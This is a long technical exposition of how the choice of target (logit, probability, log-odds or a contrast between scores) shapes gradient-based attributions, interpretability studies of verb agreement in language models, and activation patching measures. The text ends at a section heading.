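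They tested the hypothesis with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with score matching, an extra penalty that pulls the implied density towards the real one, another with a penalty that has the opposite effect, and a third with a penalty on large logit gradients. To check the densities, they generated images by raising a class's logit step by step and measured how often an independent classifier recognized the intended class.

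| Training | Accuracy of the network | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With the opposite penalty | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Next, they replaced the pixels ranked least relevant by the gradients with the image's mean value and measured the accuracy. The networks with score matching or small gradients kept more of their accuracy than the ordinary one, and the network with the opposite penalty did worst. Since these networks might differ in how well they cope with missing pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose the pixels. The gradients from the score-matching and small-gradient networks again did best.

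These results fit the hypothesis, but the repeated test casts doubt on using logit gradients as explanations. The ordinary network's own gradients were worse than another network's at finding the pixels it did not need. This suggests that the gradients contain a lot of information about photographs in general and perhaps less about one network's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

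They leave open why ordinary training would produce a realistic density. The density also may not be what matters, since a simple penalty on large gradients gave more recognizable images than score matching did. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) offers a related explanation based on robustness. If a network reacts less to unrealistic changes in an image than to realistic ones, its gradients will lie roughly along the realistic changes. Srinivas and Bordt prove that an ideal classifier has this property and find it in several kinds of networks trained to be robust.

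The density reading also affects removal tests like the one Leino and colleagues ran. If such a test removes pixels and records the change in a logit, that change is

zᵢ(x + v) − zᵢ(x) = log [ p(x + v | i) / p(x | i) ]

where v is the change to the image. The test then measures how much less typical the damaged image is under the implied density, which is not the same as how much the classification suffers. In the toy network, removing a lowers the sports-car logit by 2 and removing b lowers it by 1, so the wheels appear more important. But the sports-car probability falls much further without the roof than without the wheels. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

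### Why explaining a probability is a comparison

In the formula for the log-probability, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the derivative of the last term is the mean of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. Therefore

∇ log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ)

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum of comparisons between class i and each of the other classes, with the most weight on the most likely of those classes. Explaining a probability is therefore contrastive even when no alternative is specified. Adding the same function g to all the logits leaves every difference unchanged.

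For the toy network at a = b = 1, the weighted mean of the gradients is

0.844 × (2, 1) + 0.114 × (2, −1) + 0.042 × (0, 0) ≈ (1.916, 0.730)

Subtracting this from (2, 1) gives (0.084, 0.270). The wheels get twice as much credit as the roof for the logit, but the roof gets about three times as much as the wheels for the log-probability. This is because the two kinds of car together have 96% of the probability, and the wheels don't help distinguish them. The wheels still get a little credit because they are evidence against the third class.

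Two other targets have gradients that are multiples of this one:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ ∇ log pᵢ

∇ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = ∇ log pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

For any single input, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds therefore rank the features the same way. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability and found barely visible differences. The formula predicts this because Grad-CAM uses the gradients at one input. The heatmaps did differ for a variant that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, along which the probability changes.

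Lerma and Lucas favor probabilities in general, partly because of how networks learn. The training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability of the image's known class. The gradient of p is enough to compute the gradient of the loss, while computing it from logits requires the gradients of all of them. This is a good reason to treat the probability as the network's real output when explaining a classification. It is less relevant to someone who wants to know what in the picture looks like a car of any kind, because evidence shared by the likely classes barely changes the probability of any one of them.

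Explanations of probabilities can still be manipulated in some ways. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its gradient greatly if m is large. However, the ripple slightly alters the predictions, and methods that average over many inputs would smooth much of it out. The shift of the logits leaves every prediction unchanged, and averaging doesn't remove it.

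### "Why not other classes?"

Researchers had noticed the practical problem with logits before this theory. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, studied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a logit's value back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. On three ImageNet classifiers, the maps for the three most likely classes were almost identical, as was a map for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. They attributed this similarity to the method itself, because the same units receive relevance whichever class it starts from. To correct it, they subtracted a map for the other classes, with the score spread evenly over those classes, and kept what was left.

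Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, replaced the even spread with weights. If φₜ is the map for the logit of class t, their weighted contrast is

φₜ − Σₛ αₛ φₛ, with αₛ = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where both sums leave out class t. The weight αₛ is the share of class s in the probability that the network gives to the other classes. With 200 classes, an even spread gives each rival a weight of only 1/199, and Wang and Wang found that the resulting maps hardly differed from the plain logit maps. Subtracting only the strongest rival has another drawback. The maps for the top two classes are then exact opposites, and the third class plays no part in either.

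For plain gradients, the weighted contrast is the gradient of the log-odds, which is (0.538, 1.731) in the toy network. It is therefore proportional to the gradient of the probability. Wang and Wang prove this and extend the result to Grad-CAM and several other methods. Starting the backward pass at the probability instead of the logit thus avoids computing a separate map for each class. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same kind of result for Grad-CAM without its last step, which sets negative values to zero.

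Wang and Wang also note an inconsistency in the use of logits. A two-class classifier can have a single output, whose sigmoid is the probability of one class, or two outputs followed by softmax. The single logit in the first design corresponds to the difference between the two logits in the second. Explaining a logit therefore explains a comparison between the classes in the first design, but only one term of that comparison in the second.

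In one example, a network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". Blurring the pixels with negative credit for "albatross" should raise the albatross probability. It fell to 0.013 when the pixels were selected using the Grad-CAM map for the logit, but rose to 0.835 with the map for the probability.

They repeated this kind of test on five datasets with similar-looking classes, using only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reran it on the dataset of 200 bird species. The table shows the Grad-CAM results with blurring. Each figure is a class's average probability relative to the top two classes only. Before blurring, the averages were about 0.71 for the top class and 0.29 for the second.

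| Pixels left unblurred | Logit map, 2022 | Probability map, 2022 | Logit map, review | Probability map, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the top class | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Negative for the top class | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for the second class | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the second class | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The explanations differ most for the second class. Keeping only the pixels that the logit map marked as evidence against this class raised its relative probability from 0.29 to about 0.4. In the original results, this increase was slightly larger than the one from keeping the pixels marked as evidence for the class. The probability map clearly separated the two kinds of pixels in both studies.

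Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main results but not every detail. One equation was wrong, and the step limit in another experiment was 0.003 instead of the published 0.001. Their heatmaps also had much larger negative areas than the originals. When they applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a type of network that can mix information from distant parts of an image at every layer, most of the maps made no sense for either target. A method that follows the flow of attention through the layers worked better on this network.

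Their main objection is that the test favors the method. All the main experiments measure success by the class probability, so it is unsurprising that maps of the probability do better than maps of the logit. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the relative probability in the table, which depends only on the difference between the top two logits. In another experiment, Wang and Wang changed the images slightly in the direction of each gradient. The gradient of the probability raised the probability more, and the gradient of the logit raised the logit more, as expected from the definition of a gradient. Accuracy rose along with the probability, which is somewhat better evidence because most users care about the predicted class.

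Other comparisons disagree on whether it is better to explain the probability or the logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses classifiers with planted triggers, so it is known independently which pixels matter. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better when explaining probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and simple gradient methods did not consistently favor either. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, found the opposite for their own integration method. Switching from the probability to the logit lowered its faithfulness score in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average from a mean of about 0.40. The ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same. Their score comes from adding and removing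 pixels, and such tests often track the probability. If theirs does, the same objection would apply.

### Saturation near a probability of one

The cost of explaining a probability is that it flattens out as it approaches one. The two multiples above combine to

∇pᵢ = pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) × ∇ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

When pᵢ is close to 1, the factor 1 − pᵢ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. The log-probability has the same problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that, in language models, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, so it shrinks for tokens that the model predicts with confidence.

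Raising both inputs of the toy network from 1 to 3 makes the sports-car probability 0.997. The table gives the gradients with respect to a and b before and after this change, and for the version with 2a subtracted from every logit.

| Target | a = b = 1 | a = b = 1, minus 2a | a = b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z₁ | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Log-probability | (0.084, 0.270) | (0.084, 0.270) | (0.0002, 0.0051) |
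| Probability | (0.071, 0.228) | (0.071, 0.228) | (0.0002, 0.0051) |
| Log-odds | (0.538, 1.731) | (0.538, 1.731) | (0.095, 1.953) |

Saturation may do little harm to a single heatmap that shows only relative values, because a common factor doesn't change the ranking of the features. It matters more when the gradients are so small that noise can outweigh them, or when one averages over many images of a class, as Leino and colleagues did. The average then mostly reflects the images the network is uncertain about, because those it classifies with near certainty contribute almost nothing.

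Saturation also affects methods that remove features instead of using gradients. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a text with two cues that support the same answer. Each cue looks unimportant because the other is still there. Removing one may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

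An alternative is to explain the log-odds, which cancel shared offsets and don't flatten. Delaunay tested this with SHAP on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and found no consistent benefit on natural text. With planted rules, the log-odds were better at revealing that either of two words was enough to trigger an answer, but worse when the rule required both words. They probably did worse there because log-odds stretch the scale near zero as well as near one. When a rule requires both words, most of the shortened texts that SHAP evaluates have a probability close to zero, and log-odds magnify the tiny differences between them.

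Saturation is also the usual reason given for explaining logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for finding the components of a language model that matter to an output, uses logits partly because the softmax gradient vanishes for confident predictions. Lerma and Lucas accept logits in Grad-CAM for the same reason. They expect saturation of the probability to be less of a problem for path methods, which also collect gradients from points where the probability is still changing. However, the log-odds and the difference between two logits also avoid saturation, so a single logit isn't required.

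Contrast may also be less useful when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the bird test on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The relative probability of the top class started at 0.985. Keeping only the positive pixels left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map. Keeping only the negative pixels lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, respectively, so the probability map was still somewhat better at identifying evidence against the class. Contrast can still be useful for such images when the dominant class is wrong, because comparing it with the correct class may show what caused the error.

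### Comparing methods on the same target

Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two conflicting methods explain the same output, but this is easy to neglect. Wang and Wang trace part of the problem to software. PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, so popular attribution libraries such as Captum often apply Integrated Gradients to a logit, although its inventors used it to explain probabilities. Lerma and Lucas found that some implementations apply Grad-CAM to probabilities, although its inventors defined it for logits.

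Using one target per test makes the results of *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) easier to interpret. The study uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite GPT-2's activations as 32,768 features, few of them active at a time. Classifiers then predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. For the linear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the distance from the baseline should all equal the weight times that distance. They agreed to within a millionth, which confirms that the code is correct. If one method had explained the probability instead of the log-odds, its results would have differed, and the difference could have been mistaken for a disagreement between methods.

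For the small neural network, where the methods can differ, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Because the target was fixed, this disagreement must come from the methods.

The study then deliberately switched to another target to test for causal effects. It changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The sizes of these effects correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the sizes of the attributions for the small network. The study warns that agreement between methods therefore doesn't show that they have found the real causes. That seems right, but the weak correlations aren't clear evidence against the methods either, because the attributions explain a sentiment classifier, and GPT-2 may not use the same features to choose its next word.

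## Why "is" and not "are": explaining verb agreement in language models

The score for "wonderful" minus the score for "awful" is a typical quantity of interest for a language model. At every step, the model scores tens of thousands of tokens, and grammar, topic and word frequency all affect each score. An explanation of a single score therefore mixes largely unrelated reasons.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explanations of the score for "barking" alone tend to give the most credit to "from", the word just before it. "From" does call for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" have that ending too. When they explained the score for "barking" minus the score for "crying", "dog" got credit, and when they used "walking" instead of "crying", "stop"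 got credit.

### The agreement task

In English, a present-tense verb has to agree with its subject in number. This makes a convenient test because there are only two candidate forms and one is wrong. A second noun makes the task harder. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses the examples "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". In the second example, the nearest noun is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". A noun like this, whose number is the opposite of the subject's, is called an attractor.

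The usual quantity of interest for this task is

q(x) = s(w⁺) − s(w⁻)

where s(w⁺) is the score of the correct verb form and s(w⁻) the score of the wrong one. To see what the subtraction removes, suppose that the two scores for "The key to the cabinet" were simple sums:

- s(is) = V + T + F₁ + N
- s(are) = V + T + F₂ − N

V is the evidence that a verb comes next, T is the fit with the topic, F₁ and F₂ reflect how common each form is, and N is the evidence that the subject is singular. Subtracting the score for "are" from the score for "is" gives F₁ − F₂ + 2N. V and T cancel, but any general preference for one of the forms remains. That preference can be strong. Yao and colleagues studied versions of the Pythia models saved during training and found that after 512 steps the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was.

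### One main path through an LSTM

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) traced this difference through a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia articles. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The colleagues included Leino, Fredrikson and Datta, who had worked on the 2018 influence measure.

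To isolate the number of a subject such as "boys", they used the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys" as a number-neutral version of the word. They then applied Integrated Gradients to q along the line from this neutral version to the real word. This explains the total change in q when the subject gains its number. A general preference for one verb form is present at both ends of the line, so it cancels out.

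Next, they used the chain rule to split this total among paths through the network. The influence along one path p is the average product of the derivatives on its steps:

χ(p) = E[ ∏ ∂n₂/∂n₁ ], over all steps n₁ → n₂ in p

The influences of all the paths add up to the influence of the input. For example, if u = 2x, v = 3x and q = u + 4v, the path through u has an influence of 2 and the path through v has an influence of 12, for a total of 14.

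At each word, each layer of the LSTM computes candidate content for its memory. Gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1, control how much of this content enters the memory, how much old content stays, and how much the layer passes on. In every type of sentence, the path with the most attribution ran from the subject through the first layer's candidate content and memory into the second layer's memory. It then continued through that memory from word to word until the model had to predict the verb.

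| Sentence type | Number of paths | Main path's share, singular subject | Main path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject right before the verb | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| With a prepositional phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The shares are percentages of all positive attribution. Even 3% is a lot for one of 41,561 paths, since an equal share would be about 0.002%. But in the longer sentences, at least 90% of the positive attribution goes through other paths, so the shares alone don't show that the main path is enough for agreement.

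To test this, Lu and colleagues replaced parts of the network's activity with its average over all sentences and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the model keeps | Prepositional phrase | Prepositional phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
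| Everything except the second noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

They conclude that the main paths account for most of the model's handling of agreement, which seems a little too strong. The subject's path alone recovers only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing that path brings the model close to guessing, but doing so fixes the candidate content at the subject in both layers, which also blocks every other path through those units.

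An attractor's number travels along an equivalent path, where it counts against the correct verb. Removing that path raised accuracy from 74% to 94% for singular subjects followed by a prepositional phrase with a plural noun (last row of the table). The subject's path had the same share of positive attribution with or without an attractor. The model's errors therefore seem to come from a competing signal rather than from losing the subject's number.

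Within the main path, units 125 and 337 of the second layer's 650 consistently had the most attribution. Earlier researchers had found the same two units by switching units off, and concluded that one handled singular subjects and the other plural ones. Lu and colleagues found that both units mattered for both kinds of subject. They suggest that setting a unit to zero may not put it in a neutral state, which would make the earlier test misleading.

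### Influence patterns in BERT

Listing every path is impossible in a transformer. In BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, a single sentence has at least 10¹¹ paths if one counts attention heads separately. These heads move information between word positions. For their study of BERT, Lu and colleagues therefore defined an influence pattern, a sequence of nodes π₁, π₂, …, πₙ that stands for all the paths passing through those nodes in that order. Its influence is

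I(x, π) = E[ ∏ᵢ ∂πᵢ/∂πᵢ₋₁ ]

where the average runs over points on the line from a baseline to the input. Each factor covers every route between two neighboring nodes, so nobody has to list the routes.

Their search, called guided pattern refinement, builds a pattern step by step:

1. Start with only the input word and the quantity of interest, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
2. In the first layer, try each word position as an intermediate node and keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence.
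3. Repeat this for each later layer.
4. Between each pair of chosen positions, pick either one attention head or the skip connection, which copies a position's activations to the next layer unchanged.

For words that count against the correct verb, the search maximizes the influence on −q instead. Because the search fixes one node at a time, it can miss the best pattern. In a check on 100 words, the patterns it found over word positions had, on average, more influence than 999.96 of 1,000 random patterns. This is a weak test, since most random patterns probably have almost no influence.

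Lu and colleagues evaluated the patterns on a small six-layer BERT. They kept only the word positions in the patterns, set the rest to zero, and measured accuracy on 1,000 sentences of each type. The table also includes reflexive pronouns such as "herself", which must match an earlier noun.

| Positions kept | Verb agreement, four sentence types | Pronoun number | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|
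| All (the full model) | 96–100% | 83% | 73% |
| Influence patterns | 96–100% | 98% | 99% |
| Highest conductance in each layer | 88–93% | 71% | 95% |
| Highest internal influence in each layer | 50–71% | 68% | 50% |
| Highest attention weights | 49–63% | 56% | 65% |
| Random | 55–60% | 55% | 56% |

The reduced model is about as accurate as the full model on verbs but much more accurate on pronouns, which is suspicious. The quantity is the score of the correct form minus the score of the wrong form, and the test kept only the patterns of words that raise this difference. Choosing these patterns requires knowing the right answer, and it removes evidence for the wrong one. The test shows that the patterns contain enough information to get the answer right, but their high accuracy is not good evidence that they describe what the full model does.

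In the patterns that specify attention heads, 75.4% of those finer choices were skip connections. The subject's grammatical number often stayed at the subject's position through several layers before an attention head moved it to the verb. Attention weights alone would not show most of this route. However, keeping only these finer patterns gave just 56–70% accuracy on verb agreement, so they leave out a good deal of the model's computation.

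The patterns also suggested that the model uses some ungrammatical shortcuts. In sentences like "the farmer that the ... love", where the subject is singular and the attractor plural, the word "that" seemed to act as a singular pronoun and support "is". The verbs "love" and "hate" also supported "is", as if they were singular nouns. "Like" supported it less, and accuracy with "like" was 82%, compared with 100% for "love" and 99% for "hate". Lu and colleagues present these readings as speculation based on a few sentences.

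### Testing contrasts against grammar and on people

The LSTM and BERT studies used the difference throughout, so they don't show whether it gives better explanations than a single score. Yin and Neubig compared the two directly. They call the predicted word the target, yₜ, and the alternative the foil, y_f. For an input token xᵢ, their contrastive version of gradient × input is

S*(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [ q(yₜ|x) − q(y_f|x) ] · xᵢ

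where q(y|x) is the model's output for the word y. A second method, erasure, sets the token's embedding to zero and measures how much the difference falls. A third uses the size of the gradient without its direction.

They tested these methods on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using sentence pairs from the BLiMP dataset that differ in one grammatical point. For each of 12 types of sentence, a simple rule marks the words that determine the right answer, such as the subject of the verb. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks one of these words first, 1/2 if the best of them comes second, and so on. They averaged these scores over sentences. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2.

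| What must agree | Average distance of the deciding word | Random | Gradient × input, one word | Gradient × input, contrast | Erasure, one word | Erasure, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject, with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Verb and subject, regular plurals | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Verb and subject, irregular plurals | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
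| Reflexive pronoun and noun (number) | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Noun and "this" or "these" | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

When a distracting noun stood between subject and verb, explaining one word was worse than random ranking, and the contrast helped most there with gradient × input. When the deciding word came right before the prediction, gradient × input did better without the contrast, probably because it tends to highlight the preceding word anyway, which here was the right one. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods the advantage of the contrast grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

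The test assumes that a good explanation highlights the words that should matter. But a model may rely on other words, as the LSTM did with attractors, and an accurate explanation of that model would highlight those words and score badly. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that the model uses the wrong evidence.

In a user study, ten machine learning graduate students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave a higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses in all, over 20 pairs of easily confused words.

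| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input, one word | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrast | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, one word | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrast | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrast improved people's guesses by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050), so the benefit is small and not very certain. The task also suited the contrast, because people had to choose between two words, and a contrast explains why a model predicted one word rather than another. People also found the erasure explanations more useful with the contrast, and this improvement was much larger than the improvement in their guesses.

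### About a hundred neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than those above. The quantity they traced is

m(x) = [M(x)]_y − [M(x)]_y′

where M(x) is the list of next-token logits, y is the verb form that fits the sentence, and y′ is the other form of the same verb. For "The secretaries near the cars", m is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". They used logits and not probabilities, and compared only these two tokens.

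They paired each sentence with a counterfactual that reverses the subject's number, such as "The secretary near the cars". A neuron's attribution is the change in its activation between the two sentences multiplied by the derivative of m with respect to that activation. They computed the derivatives with one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model that holds the nonlinear steps constant.

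To test a set of neurons C, they set all the other neurons to their average activation and calculated how much of the quantity survived:

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the average difference in the full model, and m(∅) is the average difference with every neuron set to its mean. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave a faithfulness close to 1. Removing those 200 also eliminated nearly all of the difference. Ordinary neurons did as well as the sparse autoencoders that earlier work had mostly used to find compact explanations.

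These neurons are in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every word position separately. The count excludes attention heads, which are needed to carry the subject's number to the verb and kept working throughout. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, neurons in the middle layers responded to the subject noun's number at two positions, the subject and the preposition after it. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers and related to the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

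Yao and colleagues found an even smaller mechanism in the Pythia model with a billion parameters, where 18 neurons and one attention head form the main channel for agreement. The counts of 18 and 100 aren't directly comparable, because the models and the criteria for including neurons differ. Their quantity, log(p(is)/p(are)) for a singular subject, equals the logit difference. It averaged 3.21 after 2,000 training steps and 3.48 at the end of training, when the model relied on a different attention head. Similar values can evidently come from different mechanisms.

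The same paper by Arora and colleagues used a different target for questions about state capitals, the sum of the five highest logits. For those circuits, they manually removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and seemed unrelated to the task. A sum of logits includes the effect of anything that raises all five together, so a contrast between logits might have removed some of these neurons automatically, though they didn't test this.

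### Supplying a contrast in Inseq

*Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* is a tutorial for Inseq, an open-source library that applies attribution methods to text-generating models. By default, the library explains the probability of the next token. To explain something else, the user writes a function that returns the desired number at each step, registers it under a name, and selects it as the target when running the attribution. The function can take extra arguments, such as an alternative text. Inseq already includes a contrast called `contrast_prob_diff`.

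In the tutorial's example, a model translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian as "Ho salutato il manager", with the masculine article "il". The user supplies "Ho salutato la manager", with the feminine "la", as the alternative. The tutorial reports that "il" is 70% more likely than "la", which probably means a difference of 70 percentage points, and that "manager" has the most influence on the choice. After the article, the function compares the probabilities of the next word following each of the two beginnings, so what it measures changes from one step to the next.

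The built-in contrast subtracts probabilities, while the agreement studies mostly subtracted logits. Softmax can change the attribution scores, as the sports-car example showed, so the tutorial's justification for its default, that softmax doesn't affect them, is wrong in general. A user who wants the quantity from the agreement studies can register a function that returns the logit difference.

### How much depends on the alternative

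One objection to contrasts is that the explanation depends on which second word, or foil, someone chooses. This choice clearly matters for "barking" but seems to matter much less for agreement. In preliminary experiments with the LSTM, Lu and colleagues replaced the two verb forms with all the words of the correct number and all those of the wrong number, and the results hardly changed. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by how similar their explanations were. With the plural verb "go" as the target, singular verbs such as "causes", "looks" and "needs" formed one group, so replacing one with another would probably change the explanation little.

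A more serious problem is that the difference between the scores for "is" and "are" leaves out evidence common to both. The difference can be large even when the model assigns both verbs very low probabilities and predicts some other word. Explaining it doesn't show whether either verb is likely, or why the model predicts a verb at all.

A difference also doesn't show which of the two scores changed, because raising the score of "are" by 1 has the same effect on it as lowering the score of "is" by 1. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for verb forms in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Some of the model's features promoted plural verbs, but suppressing singular verbs was more important. With methods that satisfy linearity, such as gradient × input, it is easy to recover this information by also explaining the two scores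 separately. Anything that canceled in the difference appears in both explanations.

Sometimes there is no contrasting verb form whose logit can be subtracted. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared verb agreement in 29 languages. Four of these use the same verb form for all the subjects tested, so their logit difference is always zero. The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads from a run with one pronoun into a run with another, and measured the effect on either the correct form's logit or the logit difference.

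Among the 24 languages with full agreement, the important heads were more similar across languages when measured by the difference than by the single logit, as expected if the single logit also picks up evidence specific to each language. The heads selected by each measure directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun. But only the single logit allowed a comparison with the languages without agreement, and with English pairs such as "I" and "you", where the verb doesn't change. By that measure, English resembled the languages with full agreement more closely when the contrast involved the third person singular, the one case in which its verbs take a different ending.

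## Which measure to use when swapping activations in a language model

The comparison of 29 languages used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal activations from one run into another and measures how much a chosen quantity changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how the choice of quantity affects the results. They found that with some quantities, the method misses parts of the model that work against the right answer.

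### Three runs of one model

Suppose that someone wants to know which parts of a model supply the location of the Eiffel Tower. Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the right answer is "Rome".
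3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its value from the clean run.

If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones carry this information. Components that carry only the information that the text is English, or that a place name comes next, have much the same activations in both runs, so copying them changes little.

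Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can add random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a suitable second prompt exists, because noise can put the model into states that never occur in normal use.

One can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore the behavior, while the reverse shows which ones the model needs to keep it. Suppose a component works only when both A and B send it the right information. Restoring A alone then has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behavior. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behavior back, and corrupting A alone has no effect.

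### Who gets the book?

Zhang and Nanda compared measures mainly on a task called indirect object identification. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, does this well, and earlier researchers had worked out which heads it uses. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three heads, called name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

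Two more heads, the negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to and noticeably hurt the model's performance on the task. A complete explanation of why the model outputs "Mary" should include them with negative credit.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched each head in turn over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

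### Three measures of the same patch

Let r be the right answer to the clean prompt ("Mary") and r′ the right answer to the corrupted prompt ("John"). Zhang and Nanda compared three measures of a patch's effect. The first is the change in the probability of r:

P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

The second uses the logit difference, LD = z(r) − z(r′), and divides its change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

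(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. The third measure is how much closer the patch brings the model's whole output distribution to that of the clean run:

KL(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

To see how some of these quantities differ, suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.4. The table shows how four changes to the logits affect these quantities. It gives the logit difference before normalization.

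| Change | Logit of "Mary" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" up by 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.23 |
| "Mary" down by 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.23 |
| "John" down by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.03 |
| Both names up by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.17 |

Zhang and Nanda's main argument for the logit difference is that it excludes heads that raise the logits of all names, just as it excluded the evidence common to "is" and "are". Such heads get credit under both the probability and the single logit.

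### Why probability misses harmful heads

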